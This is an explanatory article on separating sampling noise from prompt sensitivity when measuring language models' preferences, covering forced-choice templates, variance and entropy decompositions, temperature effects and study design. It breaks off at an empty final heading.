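# Sampling noise and prompt sensitivity in measuring the preferences of language models

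## What can change when a language model is asked the same preference question twice?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a vast amount of writing and then, for most models in public use, train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. People now take advice from these models and give them tasks, so researchers want to know what the models favour, for example which of two policies or jokes they prefer, or which of two people's lives they value more. Researchers mostly find out by asking the model, but a single answer is weak evidence because the same model may pick one option in one run and the other in the next.

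A model may change its answer for two reasons. One is *sampling noise*, which can vary the answer even when the prompt (the text the model receives) stays exactly the same, because the answer comes from a random draw. The other is *prompt variation*, such as rewording the question or reordering the options, which can shift the odds in that draw even when a human reader would see no change of substance. Either one makes a model look inconsistent, but they may have different implications for whether the model has a preference at all.

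### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The new token joins the text and the process starts again. The formula is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

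where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that the user or the developer chooses. Suppose a prompt asks for "A" or "B", the score of "A" is one point higher, and no other token has a serious chance. At a temperature of 1 the model answers "A" about 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88%, and at 2 it is 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the token with the highest score wins every time, a setting known as greedy decoding.

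A model's *choice probability* for an option is the probability that it picks that option under a fixed prompt and temperature. When the answer is a single letter, a researcher with access to the token probabilities can read it from them. Longer answers are harder because many sentences can express the same choice. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) define the choice probability as the total probability of every text that means "I choose this option". Nobody can list all those texts, and many companies don't reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimate it by running the prompt repeatedly and counting how often the model picks each option. The estimate is rough when there are few runs. If a model is equally likely to pick either of two options, it will still pick one of them at least seven times in about a third of sets of ten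 runs.

Greedy decoding makes the repeats unnecessary, and some researchers use it for that reason. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how models rank 16 values, used it throughout to keep sampling noise out of the rankings. But a model then gives the same answer every time whether its scores for "A" and "B" are almost equal or far apart, so the answers don't show how strong the preference is. Greedy decoding also doesn't remove the effects of changing the prompt, and the same study asked each question in five phrasings.

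### Ways of re-asking one question

Most of this research uses *forced choice*, in which the model must pick one of two options. A common template comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It presents two outcomes as observations about the world, labeled Option A and Option B, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and an instruction to reply with only a letter. For example, the outcomes might be a 10% decline in global poverty rates and a national carbon tax in the United States, both from the paper's list. A researcher can repeat this question in several ways.

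| Change | The example afterwards | Same question? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical repeat | The same text, run again | Yes |
| Paraphrase | "Which of these choices would you select?" | Yes, if the new words keep the meaning |
| Reversed options | The carbon tax comes first, as Option A | Yes |
| New labels | Options 1 and 2, or Red and Blue | Yes |
| Another answer format | Reasoning before the letter, a rating from 0 to 100, or an extra answer for "equal" | Arguable |
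| Inverted question | "Which would you rather avoid?" | Yes, with the answer reversed |
| Framing change | Poverty rates "stay at 90% of their present level" | Arguable |
| Persona | "You are Joe Biden" comes before the question | No |
| Added context | A long software log comes before the question | Yes, if the log has no bearing on it |

Only repeating the identical prompt isolates sampling noise. Every other row changes the prompt, so a different answer counts as inconsistency only if the question still means the same thing.

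Reversed options and new labels are the easiest cases to defend. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) swaps the two options wherever they occur in the prompt and leaves every other word and punctuation mark alone, so a difference in meaning can't explain a different answer. Even superficial changes like these affect answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reversed the direction of the answer scale in survey questions, or changed whether models answered with only an option's identifier or with its text. The answers of all the models tested shifted significantly, often by more than answers differ between human populations from different cultures.

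Paraphrasing a preference question can change its meaning. *Value Leakage* (2026) asks models to rate activities from 0 to 100 in three wordings. One asks how much the model would like the user to do the activity, and another asks how enthusiastic the model is about doing it itself. A model could consistently want someone else to go running and have no enthusiasm for running. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) replaced phrases such as "your life" with "human life" so that models would refuse less often. This is a sensible fix, but it turns a question about oneself into a question about people in general. The forced-choice template doesn't specify whether the outcome the model rejects will fail to happen. A paraphrase that specifies this may seem to its author like the same question, but it settles a point that the original left to the model.

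The wording of the question can also determine whether a preference appears at all. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) had models choose between items such as names, cities and numbers under many prompts. It used Levene's test, which compares how widely sets of numbers spread, to check whether the winning rates varied more from prompt to prompt than natural noise would produce. They did, and the study concludes that individual preferences appear under some prompts and not others. Prompts with decisive or judgmental vocabulary brought out stronger preferences than prompts with aesthetic or psychological vocabulary. But asking which name is more pleasing and asking which name should win are arguably different questions.

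Changing the answer format changes the task as well as the text. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses two versions of the forced-choice template, one that requires a letter immediately and one that lets the model reason first. In the reasoning version, the model does more computation before it answers, and each token of the reasoning is sampled, so the final letter depends on those earlier random draws. In one of its settings, *Mind the Gap* offers "Equal Preference" and "Depends / Cannot Decide" alongside the two values. Forced choice doesn't allow these answers, so a model that picks one of them isn't contradicting an earlier "A".

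An inverted question carries the same information as the original, so a consistent respondent should give the opposite answer. If the model names the same option as both the one to prefer and the one to avoid, at least one answer reflects something other than a preference between the outcomes. *Framing changes*, which are more contentious, redescribe the outcomes themselves, for instance as lives saved instead of lives lost. The facts stay the same, so under standard decision theory the choice should too, although a description can also hint at what the speaker regards as normal. Mazeika and colleagues use "framing" for a milder change, rewording the question without changing the outcomes, which the table lists as paraphrase.

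A persona changes who is supposed to be answering, so it would be odd to call the resulting change in preferences instability. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians, its preferences as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its preferences as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its preferences as Donald Trump. Some protocols nevertheless treat a role as neutral. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) randomises the order and identifiers of its options, and varies its instructions by rewording the comparison and by including or leaving out a role, which for jokes is that of a professional comedian. These changes are meant to keep the task the same, but comedians may well find different jokes funny, in which case part of what looks like prompt variation is a correct response to the role.

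### From choices to a preference score

Single choices become more useful when combined into one scale, as Mazeika and colleagues did for 500 outcomes and 23 models. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, and they presented each pair they tested in both orders. An option's *pooled choice rate* is the share of times it was picked, averaged over all prompts and repeats. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them, starting at random and then concentrating on pairs whose members looked close in value or had so far appeared in few comparisons.

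To these rates they fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model that gives each outcome a bell-shaped distribution of utility instead of a single value. An outcome $x$ has a mean utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$p_{xy} = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. If the poverty outcome has a mean of 1.2, the carbon tax a mean of 0.4, and each a variance of 0.5, then the formula divides 0.8 by 1 and predicts that the model picks the poverty outcome 79% of the time. Larger variances with the same means would move the prediction towards 50%. The fitting procedure finds the means and variances that best reproduce the observed rates. Because it uses only pooled rates, the variances include both randomness in the draws under each prompt and disagreement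 between prompts, and the fit can't separate the two.

A good fit means that one ranking accounts for most of the choices. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit by predicting choices in comparisons that the procedure hadn't used, and accuracy was higher for larger models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied the same method to seven newer models and predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944. They also give a reason not to read too much into these scores. Promising a model that its preferred outcomes would receive funding if its essay or translation won a competition hardly changed the quality of the work. Blind judges favoured the version written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Plainly urging the model to try hard produced the better version 76.8% of the time.

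Mazeika and colleagues tested whether wording the questions differently changed the utilities they measured for two models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, added typing errors, rephrased the question and replaced the labels A and B with others. For each version they fitted the utilities again and computed the Pearson correlation between the lists of mean utilities. They report high correlations throughout, with randomly generated utilities as a baseline. They also placed the questions inside long logs of software work, and the utilities of seven outcomes changed little across ten points in the log.

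These checks are good evidence that the broad ranking survives rewording, but much weaker evidence that individual choices do. If a list runs from an asteroid impact to a cure for poverty, its rankings will correlate under almost any wording, because the extremes stay in place while neighbours in the middle swap. If two sets of utilities follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.95, about 10% of all pairs are in opposite orders in the two sets. For 500 outcomes, that is about 12,600 reversed pairs, and even a correlation of 0.99 leaves about 5,600. The reversals are concentrated among outcomes of similar value, where a researcher would most want to know what the model prefers.

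Correlation also ignores changes of scale. If a new wording halved every mean utility and left the variances unchanged, the correlation would be 1, but the model would choose the poverty outcome over the carbon tax 66% of the time instead of 79%. And because each utility is based on an average over both orders of the options and many comparisons, opposite shifts can cancel before anyone computes a correlation.

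### What a pooled rate of 50% leaves open

Suppose a researcher asks the poverty and carbon tax question in two wordings, runs each a hundred times, and finds that the model picked each outcome in half of the 200 runs. This pooled choice rate could arise in two ways. The model may have split fifty-fifty under both wordings, in which case all the variation is sampling noise. Or it may have picked the poverty outcome every time under one wording and the carbon tax every time under the other, in which case all the variation comes from the prompt.

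The rate also depends on which prompts the researcher includes. Adding two wordings under which the decided model always chooses the poverty outcome would raise its rate from 50% to 75%, though the model itself is unchanged. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the natural distribution of ways to ask a question, so the analyst has to choose the weights, and different weights can lead to different conclusions. They gave equal weight to six *question forms*, made from three templates and two option orders, and put 1,367 moral scenarios to 28 models in each form at a temperature of 1.

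Because the researchers counted answers separately for each form of the question, they could distinguish models that were uncertain under every form from models that only appeared uncertain because their answers depended on the form. They found both kinds in scenarios where one action was clearly right. They consider a model hard to interpret when it answers confidently under each form but inconsistently across them. Such a model seems to hold a definite belief, but which belief depends on the form of the question.

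## How is the total variation split into two parts?

A researcher who counts the answers to each prompt separately can calculate how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from random sampling and how much comes from the prompt. The calculation uses the law of total variance, under which the total variance equals the average variance among answers to the same prompt plus the variance of the average answers across prompts.

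### The split for a single choice

Score an answer 1 if the model picks the poverty outcome and 0 if it picks the carbon tax. Let $p(z)$ be the choice probability of the poverty outcome under question form $z$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p(z)$ over all the forms. A score that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a variance of $p(1-p)$. This reaches its maximum of 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and falls to zero when the answer is certain. If the researcher picks a form at random, the answer is 1 with probability $\bar p$, so the total variance is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. It splits as follows:

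$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathrm{E}_z\big[p(z)(1-p(z))\big] + \mathrm{Var}_z\big[p(z)\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{E}_z$ is the average over forms and $\mathrm{Var}_z$ is the variance across them. The first term on the right is sampling noise and the second is prompt variation. The equation holds because the first term equals $\bar p - \mathrm{E}_z[p(z)^2]$ and the second equals $\mathrm{E}_z[p(z)^2] - \bar p^2$, so they add up to the total variance, $\bar p - \bar p^2$. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same formulas for tests of ability, with test questions in place of question forms.

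Three imaginary models with a pooled choice rate of 50% show what the split adds.

| Model | Choice probability | Sampling noise | Prompt variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipping | 0.5 under every prompt | 0.25 | 0 |
| Prompt-driven | 1 under half the prompts, 0 under the rest | 0 | 0.25 |
| Order-sensitive | 0.9 in one option order, 0.1 in the other | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Doubling these numbers gives rates of disagreement. If the researcher runs one prompt twice, the two answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% for the order-sensitive model. If the researcher picks a prompt at random for each run, the answers differ 50% of the time. The extra 32 percentage points are twice the prompt variation.

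This works only if the runs are independent, so each must start in a new conversation. Wang notes that experiments on people can't meet this condition, because people can't completely forget their previous thoughts.

### The same split in bits

Scherrer and colleagues measured uncertainty with entropy instead of variance. For a choice between two options, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

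An even split has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain answer has none. Their *marginal action entropy* is the entropy of the pooled probability, $H(\bar p)$. Their *average question-form-specific action entropy*, or QF-E, is the average of the entropies under the separate forms. *Question-form consistency*, or QF-C, starts at 1 and falls as the probabilities under the separate forms diverge from the pooled one. The measure of divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and when all forms have equal weight its average is exactly the gap between the two entropies. So

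$$H(\bar p) = \text{QF-E} + (1 - \text{QF-C})$$

QF-E corresponds to sampling noise, and 1 − QF-C corresponds to prompt variation. For the order-sensitive model, the total of 1 bit splits into 0.469 bits of sampling noise and 0.531 bits of prompt variation.

Sampling noise makes up 36% of this model's variance but 47% of its entropy, because a 90–10 split has 36% of the maximum variance and 47% of the maximum entropy. Both figures are correct, but a share from a study that uses entropy isn't comparable with one from a study that uses variance.

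Scherrer and colleagues counted a model as certain if its QF-E was below 0.7, which corresponds to a split of about 80–20, and as inconsistent if its QF-C was below 0.6. By these standards, the order-sensitive model is both certain and inconsistent.

### What the 2023 survey found

The survey had 687 moral scenarios with a clearly preferable action, such as slowing down for a pedestrian, and 680 dilemmas, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. One template asked for the letter A or B, another asked the model to repeat its chosen option word for word, and the third asked, yes or no, whether it preferred one action over the other. Each model answered all six question forms five times for each clear scenario and ten times for each dilemma.

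Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the dilemmas. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, were more decisive in the dilemmas, with splits of around 80–20 on average.

The split was most useful for explaining six small models whose pooled answers looked uncertain even in the clear scenarios. Three of them, OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, were confident under each question form but inconsistent across forms. The researchers read the answers and found that both the option order and the template affected them. The other three, Google's flan-t5-small and two small BLOOMZ models from the BigScience project, were consistent across forms but uncertain under each.

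A model's consistency changed little between the clear scenarios and the dilemmas. This suggests that sensitivity to the question form depended more on the model than on how hard the question was. The scoring makes this result slightly harder to interpret, because the researchers entered a probability of 0.5 when a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question, so a consistent refusal counted as complete uncertainty.

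These results describe models from 2023. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 scenarios based on the same dilemmas, with the same six forms and ten runs of each. For 19 of the models, the median probability of choosing the action that broke a moral rule was below 0.5, and for most developers the newer releases tended to be below 0.25. We can't work out the split from these pooled probabilities, but they do limit the size of both parts. The total variance is at most 0.1875 when the pooled probability is 0.25, and at most 0.09 when it is 0.1. The newer models therefore have less variation of either kind in many of these dilemmas.

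### Correcting for a small number of runs

With $M$ runs per prompt, the estimate of $p(z)$ has variance $p(1-p)/M$, so the estimated rates will differ between prompts even if the true probabilities are identical. On average, this adds the sampling noise divided by $M$ to the apparent prompt variation. For the coin-flipping model with five runs per prompt, the excess is 0.05, a fifth of the total variance, even though the prompts have no effect.

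Suppose this model answers six question forms five times each and picks the poverty outcome 1, 3, 2, 4, 2 and 3 times. The six rates run from 0.2 to 0.8 and have a sample variance of 0.044, which includes sampling noise. The researcher estimates this noise from the repeats by averaging $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ over the forms, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, and multiplying by $M/(M-1) = 5/4$. The result is 0.267, and dividing it by five gives 0.053, the variance between forms that noise alone would produce. Subtracting this from 0.044 leaves −0.009, so the data give no evidence of prompt variation, even though the rates differ widely.

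An estimate of a variance can be negative, even though the true variance can't be. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) sets such estimates to zero and lists them in the results. A negative estimate means the design couldn't separate the component from noise, so the component may still exist.

Adding more prompts doesn't remove the excess, because it is present at every prompt and averaging doesn't cancel it. Wang showed this on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, by estimating how much the gap between two models varied from problem to problem. Wang used five answers per problem for the estimate and treated the value from 1,000 answers per problem as the truth. Without the correction, the estimate had a relative error of about 70% even with 2,000 resampled problems. A preference study that averages over thousands of option pairs would have the same kind of error,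 and the large sample would make its estimate look precise.

Estimated entropy has a similar bias. With five runs per form, the coin-flipping model would have an average QF-E of about 0.83 bits instead of 1, and about 0.14 of the missing 0.17 bits would show up as inconsistency. With ten runs, the false inconsistency would be about 0.06 bits. Scherrer and colleagues put their estimated rates directly into the formulas, so their scores contain some of this bias. It is well below the 0.4-bit threshold for calling a model inconsistent, but it could raise a model that was already close above that threshold.

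Sampling noise is best estimated separately for each prompt. A researcher could also run the whole set of prompts several times and measure how much the overall rate varies, but this discards most of the information. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five random answers each, noise estimates based on the overall rates had about 500 times the variance of those made prompt by prompt.

### How to spend a fixed number of calls

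Suppose the researcher wants the pooled choice rate for a large population of prompts and can afford 100 calls to the model. With $Z$ prompts drawn at random and $M$ runs of each, the variance of the estimated rate is

$$\frac{\text{prompt variation}}{Z} + \frac{\text{sampling noise}}{ZM}$$

The table applies this to a model with the same two components as the order-sensitive model, 0.16 and 0.09. The standard error is the square root of the variance and gives the typical size of the error in the estimate.

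| Prompts | Runs of each | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.1609 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0169 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.0041 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

Sampling noise contributes 0.0009 in every row because the total number of calls is always 100. The rest of the variation depends on the number of prompts, so for estimating the pooled rate, a new prompt is at least as useful as another run of an old one. But a researcher who runs each prompt only once can't measure the split, since each prompt's observed rate is either 0 or 1. Running 50 prompts twice each makes the split measurable but the pooled rate slightly less precise.

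A researcher who follows the first row and runs one prompt 100 times might see the poverty outcome win 90 times, calculate a standard error of 0.03 from the repeats, and report a narrow interval around 0.9, even though the pooled rate is 0.5. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) simulated this kind of mistake and found that the interval misses the true value more often as a study collects more test items, because the interval shrinks while the error from using a single prompt stays the same.

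Messing also tested the remedy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Using estimated variance components to choose the numbers of questions, prompts and runs halved the estimation error compared with the standard single-prompt method at the same cost. To find the largest component, Messing recommends a pilot study with at least 30 questions, two prompts and three runs of each combination, or about 180 calls. Usable estimates of the components require at least three prompts and five runs.

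Three prompts are very few for estimating a variance. Messing found that with so few, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 80–90% of the time, though a simulation-based method of building the intervals corrected this. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), which concerns models that grade text, reports a similar limit. In its 200 simulated studies, estimates of the phrasing component from three phrasings of the grading instructions were right on average but individually imprecise. Three phrasings were still more informative than repeats of one prompt when a judge always gave the same grade to the same prompt, because the repeats then produced a perfect reliability score of 1.000 however much rephrasing changed the grades.

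### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory* uses estimates of variance components to plan studies. Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced it in 1963 to assess the reliability of measurements of people. The theory treats each measurement as one sample from all the measurements the researcher could have taken. Conditions that vary between these measurements, such as the examiner, the day or the wording, are called *facets*. A generalizability study estimates how much variance each facet contributes, and a decision study uses those estimates to predict how precise other designs would be, as in the table of 100 calls.

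A facet is random if the researcher could have swapped its conditions for others of the same kind, and fixed if the study includes every condition of interest. In *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others*, the kind of rater is a fixed facet. The raters were older adults and people answering on their behalf, and the researchers didn't want to generalise to any other kind. Messing treats the wording of a prompt as random, because a researcher could have written it differently, and treats temperature and the choice of model as fixed.

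The order of two options is also best treated as fixed, since there are only two orders and a researcher can use both. This matters a lot for the order-sensitive model, whose prompt variation comes entirely from order. If the researcher runs one wording 50 times in each order, the order effect cancels exactly and the variance of the pooled rate is 0.0009. The variance was 0.0025 when 100 prompts were drawn at random and the order was left to chance.

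A researcher who uses several wordings should present each one in both orders. This is a *fully crossed* design. The six forms in the survey of moral scenarios have this structure, so treating them as six unrelated prompts would hide where the variation comes from. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) makes the same point about 36 prompt wrappers built from two components with six versions each. Treating them as 36 interchangeable draws mixes the effects of the two components with the effect of their interaction.

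Suppose a model gives these choice probabilities for the poverty outcome under the survey's three templates:

| Template | Poverty first | Carbon tax first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Repeated option | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Yes or no | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The total variance is again 0.25, of which 0.183 is sampling noise and 0.067 is prompt variation. Because the design is crossed, we can split the prompt variation further into 0.040 from order, 0.020 from the template, and 0.007 from the interaction between them. The interaction arises because order matters more under some templates than others. Order changes the probability by 0.6 when the model answers with a letter, but by only 0.2 when it answers yes or no. The size of the interaction depends on the scale, since a constant shift in the log-odds of a choice produces unequal shifts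 in probability. Averaging each template over both orders removes the order effect and the interaction from the pooled rate, leaving the template as the only source of prompt variation.

### Which prompts to include

Like the pooled choice rate, the split depends on which prompts the researcher includes. In generalizability theory, these prompts form the *universe* of admissible conditions, which the researcher must define. Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* gives the example of an imaginary investigator, Smith, who is planning a writing test. Smith might accept only college instructors with a PhD in English as raters, while another investigator might accept a different group. Neither choice would be a statistical mistake, but the two investigators would be measuring reliability over different universes.

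The order-sensitive model's prompt variation depends on how many prompts use each order. With equal numbers of prompts in each order, it is 0.16. If three quarters of the prompts put the options in the order that favours the poverty outcome, the pooled rate rises to 0.7 and the prompt variation falls to 0.12. If the researcher uses only that order, the pooled rate is 0.9 and the prompt variation is zero. The sampling noise is 0.09 in every case, but only because this model is equally noisy in both orders.

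The way researchers produce paraphrases can also bias the estimate of prompt variation up or down. Messing had a language model rephrase one instruction and regards the resulting estimate as a lower bound, because such rephrasings may be more alike than instructions written by different people. Paraphrases that change the meaning of the question raise the estimate. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, note that even people find it hard to write several prompts with exactly the same intent. They had a model translate an English prompt through two randomly chosen languages and back into English, since translation is meant to change the words and keep the meaning. This method mostly varies the phrasing, so it can't measure the effects of option order or answer format.

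Kunievsky and Evans add a component for changes in what the user wants to know. One of their prompts asks how long a delivery route through San Francisco will take, and they vary both the wording and the number of stops. They split the variance of the answers into a share due to purpose (here, the number of stops), a share due to wording, and a remainder that includes sampling noise. They divide the purpose share by the sum of the purpose and wording shares to measure how much of the predictable variation reflects the substance of the request.

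In a preference study, the pair of outcomes on offer would take the place of purpose. If a model's average choice probability had a variance of 0.12 across pairs, and rewording added 0.03 within pairs, the ratio would be 0.12/0.15, or 0.8. Like the other figures, it would depend on what the researcher chose to include. Adding more one-sided choices, such as an asteroid impact against a cure for poverty, could raise the ratio even if the model remained just as sensitive to wording on the original pairs.

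## Is sampling noise a property of the model or of the temperature setting?

Sampling noise depends on both. The model and the prompt determine how far apart the scores of the two answers are, and the temperature determines how often the model gives each answer for a given gap. A researcher can therefore change how much of the variation in answers comes from sampling noise and how much from the prompts by changing only the temperature.

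When the answer is a single token and only two tokens have a serious chance, the temperature formula becomes simpler. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the poverty outcome minus the score of the carbon tax. The choice probability of the poverty outcome is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

which is the logistic function of the score gap divided by the temperature. Suppose the gap is +1 under one wording and −0.5 under another. The variance formula from the previous section gives these results:

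| Temperature | $p$, first wording | $p$, second wording | Sampling noise | Prompt variation | Share from prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.438 | 0.241 | 0.009 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.378 | 0.216 | 0.031 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.151 | 0.094 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.076 | 0.038 | 0.210 | 85% |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 100% |

In this example, lowering the temperature turns sampling noise into disagreement between the two wordings, until they contradict each other every time. The total variation stays between 0.244 and 0.250, so the answers don't become more stable overall.

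Greedy decoding ignores how strong a preference is and depends only on the sign of the gap, so it can also make an undecided model look as if the wording controls its answers. If the gaps were +0.1 and −0.1, the model would pick each outcome about half the time at a temperature of 1, and the prompts would account for only 0.25% of the variation. At a temperature of zero, they would account for all of it. Greedy decoding can also hide a real effect of wording. With gaps of +3 and +0.1, the model picks the poverty outcome 95% and 52% of the time at a temperature of 1, but every time at zero.

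The gap $\Delta$ between two options' logits doesn't depend on the temperature $T$, and a researcher can recover it from the probability $p$ of choosing the first option with $\Delta = T\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 0.881 at a temperature of 0.5 and one of 0.731 at a temperature of 1 both imply a gap of 1. Studies at different temperatures can therefore be compared, unless the software discards unlikely tokens before the draw, as the top-p and top-k settings do. The formula works badly for one-sided choices. If all twenty runs give the same answer, the researcher can conclude only that the gap is probably large.

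Running a prompt more times doesn't remove the dependence on temperature. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, write a model's answer as a mean plus noise from each draw, both defined for a fixed model, prompt template and sampling configuration. Averaging many draws removes the noise, but the mean still depends on that configuration. In the table, the pooled choice rate is 0.57 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.50 as the temperature approaches zero.

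A temperature of 1 is arguably the model's own. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, use it as their default because it probably matches the setting in training, in which case the samples follow the probabilities the model learned. That makes 1 the least arbitrary choice for a study, though results at 1 don't show how the model will behave at other settings.

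### Different answers at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the token with the highest score, but commercial servers can still return different answers to the same prompt. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change that order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed only controls the random choice of token.

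*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines a cause of varying answers that remains even when every request runs alone. Many servers store their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the same text recurs, which changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass. Preference studies send the same text repeatedly, so this could easily affect them.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that these tiny differences change the answer only when the top two scores are almost equal. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured them in four open models by running each prompt 50 times alongside varying batches of other questions. They recorded token probabilities rather than the generated text, at a temperature of 1. About 90% of these probabilities barely moved, and roughly 1% varied by five percentage points. The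 probabilities that moved noticeably were between 0.1 and 0.9, even though the underlying scores varied by similar amounts across the whole range. The logistic formula explains this, because at a temperature of 1 a small change in the gap between two scores changes the probability by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. That factor is a quarter for an even split and about a hundredth when the model is 99% certain.

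A researcher who repeats a prompt at temperature zero and gets different answers would record this as variation within the prompt, although no random draw took place. This variation should affect single-letter answers only when the top options are almost equally likely. It has more chances to affect longer answers, because one changed token alters the text that all later tokens depend on. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

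### Randomness in the reasoning

The logistic formula describes a single draw. A model that reasons before answering may make hundreds of draws before it reaches the letter, and an early one can change the direction of the argument. Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning texts favour the poverty outcome and the rest favour the carbon tax, and the model then picks the option it argued for 98% of the time. Overall, it picks the poverty outcome 59.6% of the time. If we treat the reasoning texts like prompts and split the sampling noise again, 92% of it comes from differences between the texts and 8% from the final letter.

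A researcher who looked only at the probability of the final letter would see either 98% or 2% and conclude that the model had a firm preference. Greedy decoding has a similar problem because it produces only one reasoning text, which may be one of the 40% that favour the carbon tax.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested the effect of reasoning on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The model compared pairs of countries on six traits, such as which has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy, with each pair shown in both orders. It chose the same country in both orders 87.7% of the time when it had to answer immediately, and 81.6% of the time when it could reason for up to 768 tokens. The researchers conclude that reasoning adds noise. They may well be right, but a stronger option order effect would also lower the figure, and this comparison alone can't separate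 the two.

Other evidence suggests that reasoning can make answers more uniform. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked people and models to rate whether someone had broken a rule, for example by bringing a guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs. They tested Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini at several levels of reasoning effort. The spread of ratings came closest to the human spread with no reasoning for Gemini and minimal reasoning for GPT-5 Mini. Since the models' ratings generally varied less than people's, this suggests that more reasoning narrowed their spread. Whether reasoning adds noise probably depends on how consistently the model's arguments tend to reach the same conclusion.

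### Reading probabilities or counting answers

Reading token probabilities can replace many runs with one call. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025), a guide to collecting word ratings from models, describes averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, the result is 4.4.

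For forced choices, the usual shortcut is to compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token. This can give the wrong result when the model often begins its answer another way. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.3 and "B" 0.2, and the other half of the answers open with a phrase such as "I would choose", with 80% of those going on to pick B. Comparing the two letters suggests that the model picks A 60% of the time, but counting complete answers shows that it picks B 60% of the time. Instructing the model to reply with only a letter reduces this problem, though it may still refuse or explain itself. If the model normally reasons before answering, the probability of a letter before any reasoning measures a different task, which is answering without reasoning.

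Researchers have little choice of method with many current models, because they often can't change the temperature or obtain token probabilities. Anthropic tells developers to omit the temperature setting for Claude Fable 5.2, and they can't turn off the model's reasoning. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1 as the only permitted temperature for the previous version. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* states only that the available settings differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message showing that GPT-5 nano accepts only a temperature of 1. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support token probabilities, although one user did obtain some from GPT-5.1. Nunes and colleagues describe token probabilities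 as either unavailable or unreliable in leading models.

With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, researchers can set any temperature and read every probability. With many closed models, they can only count answers at the default temperature, so they can measure how the answers split at that setting but not how the split would change at other temperatures.

### What happens when researchers vary the temperature

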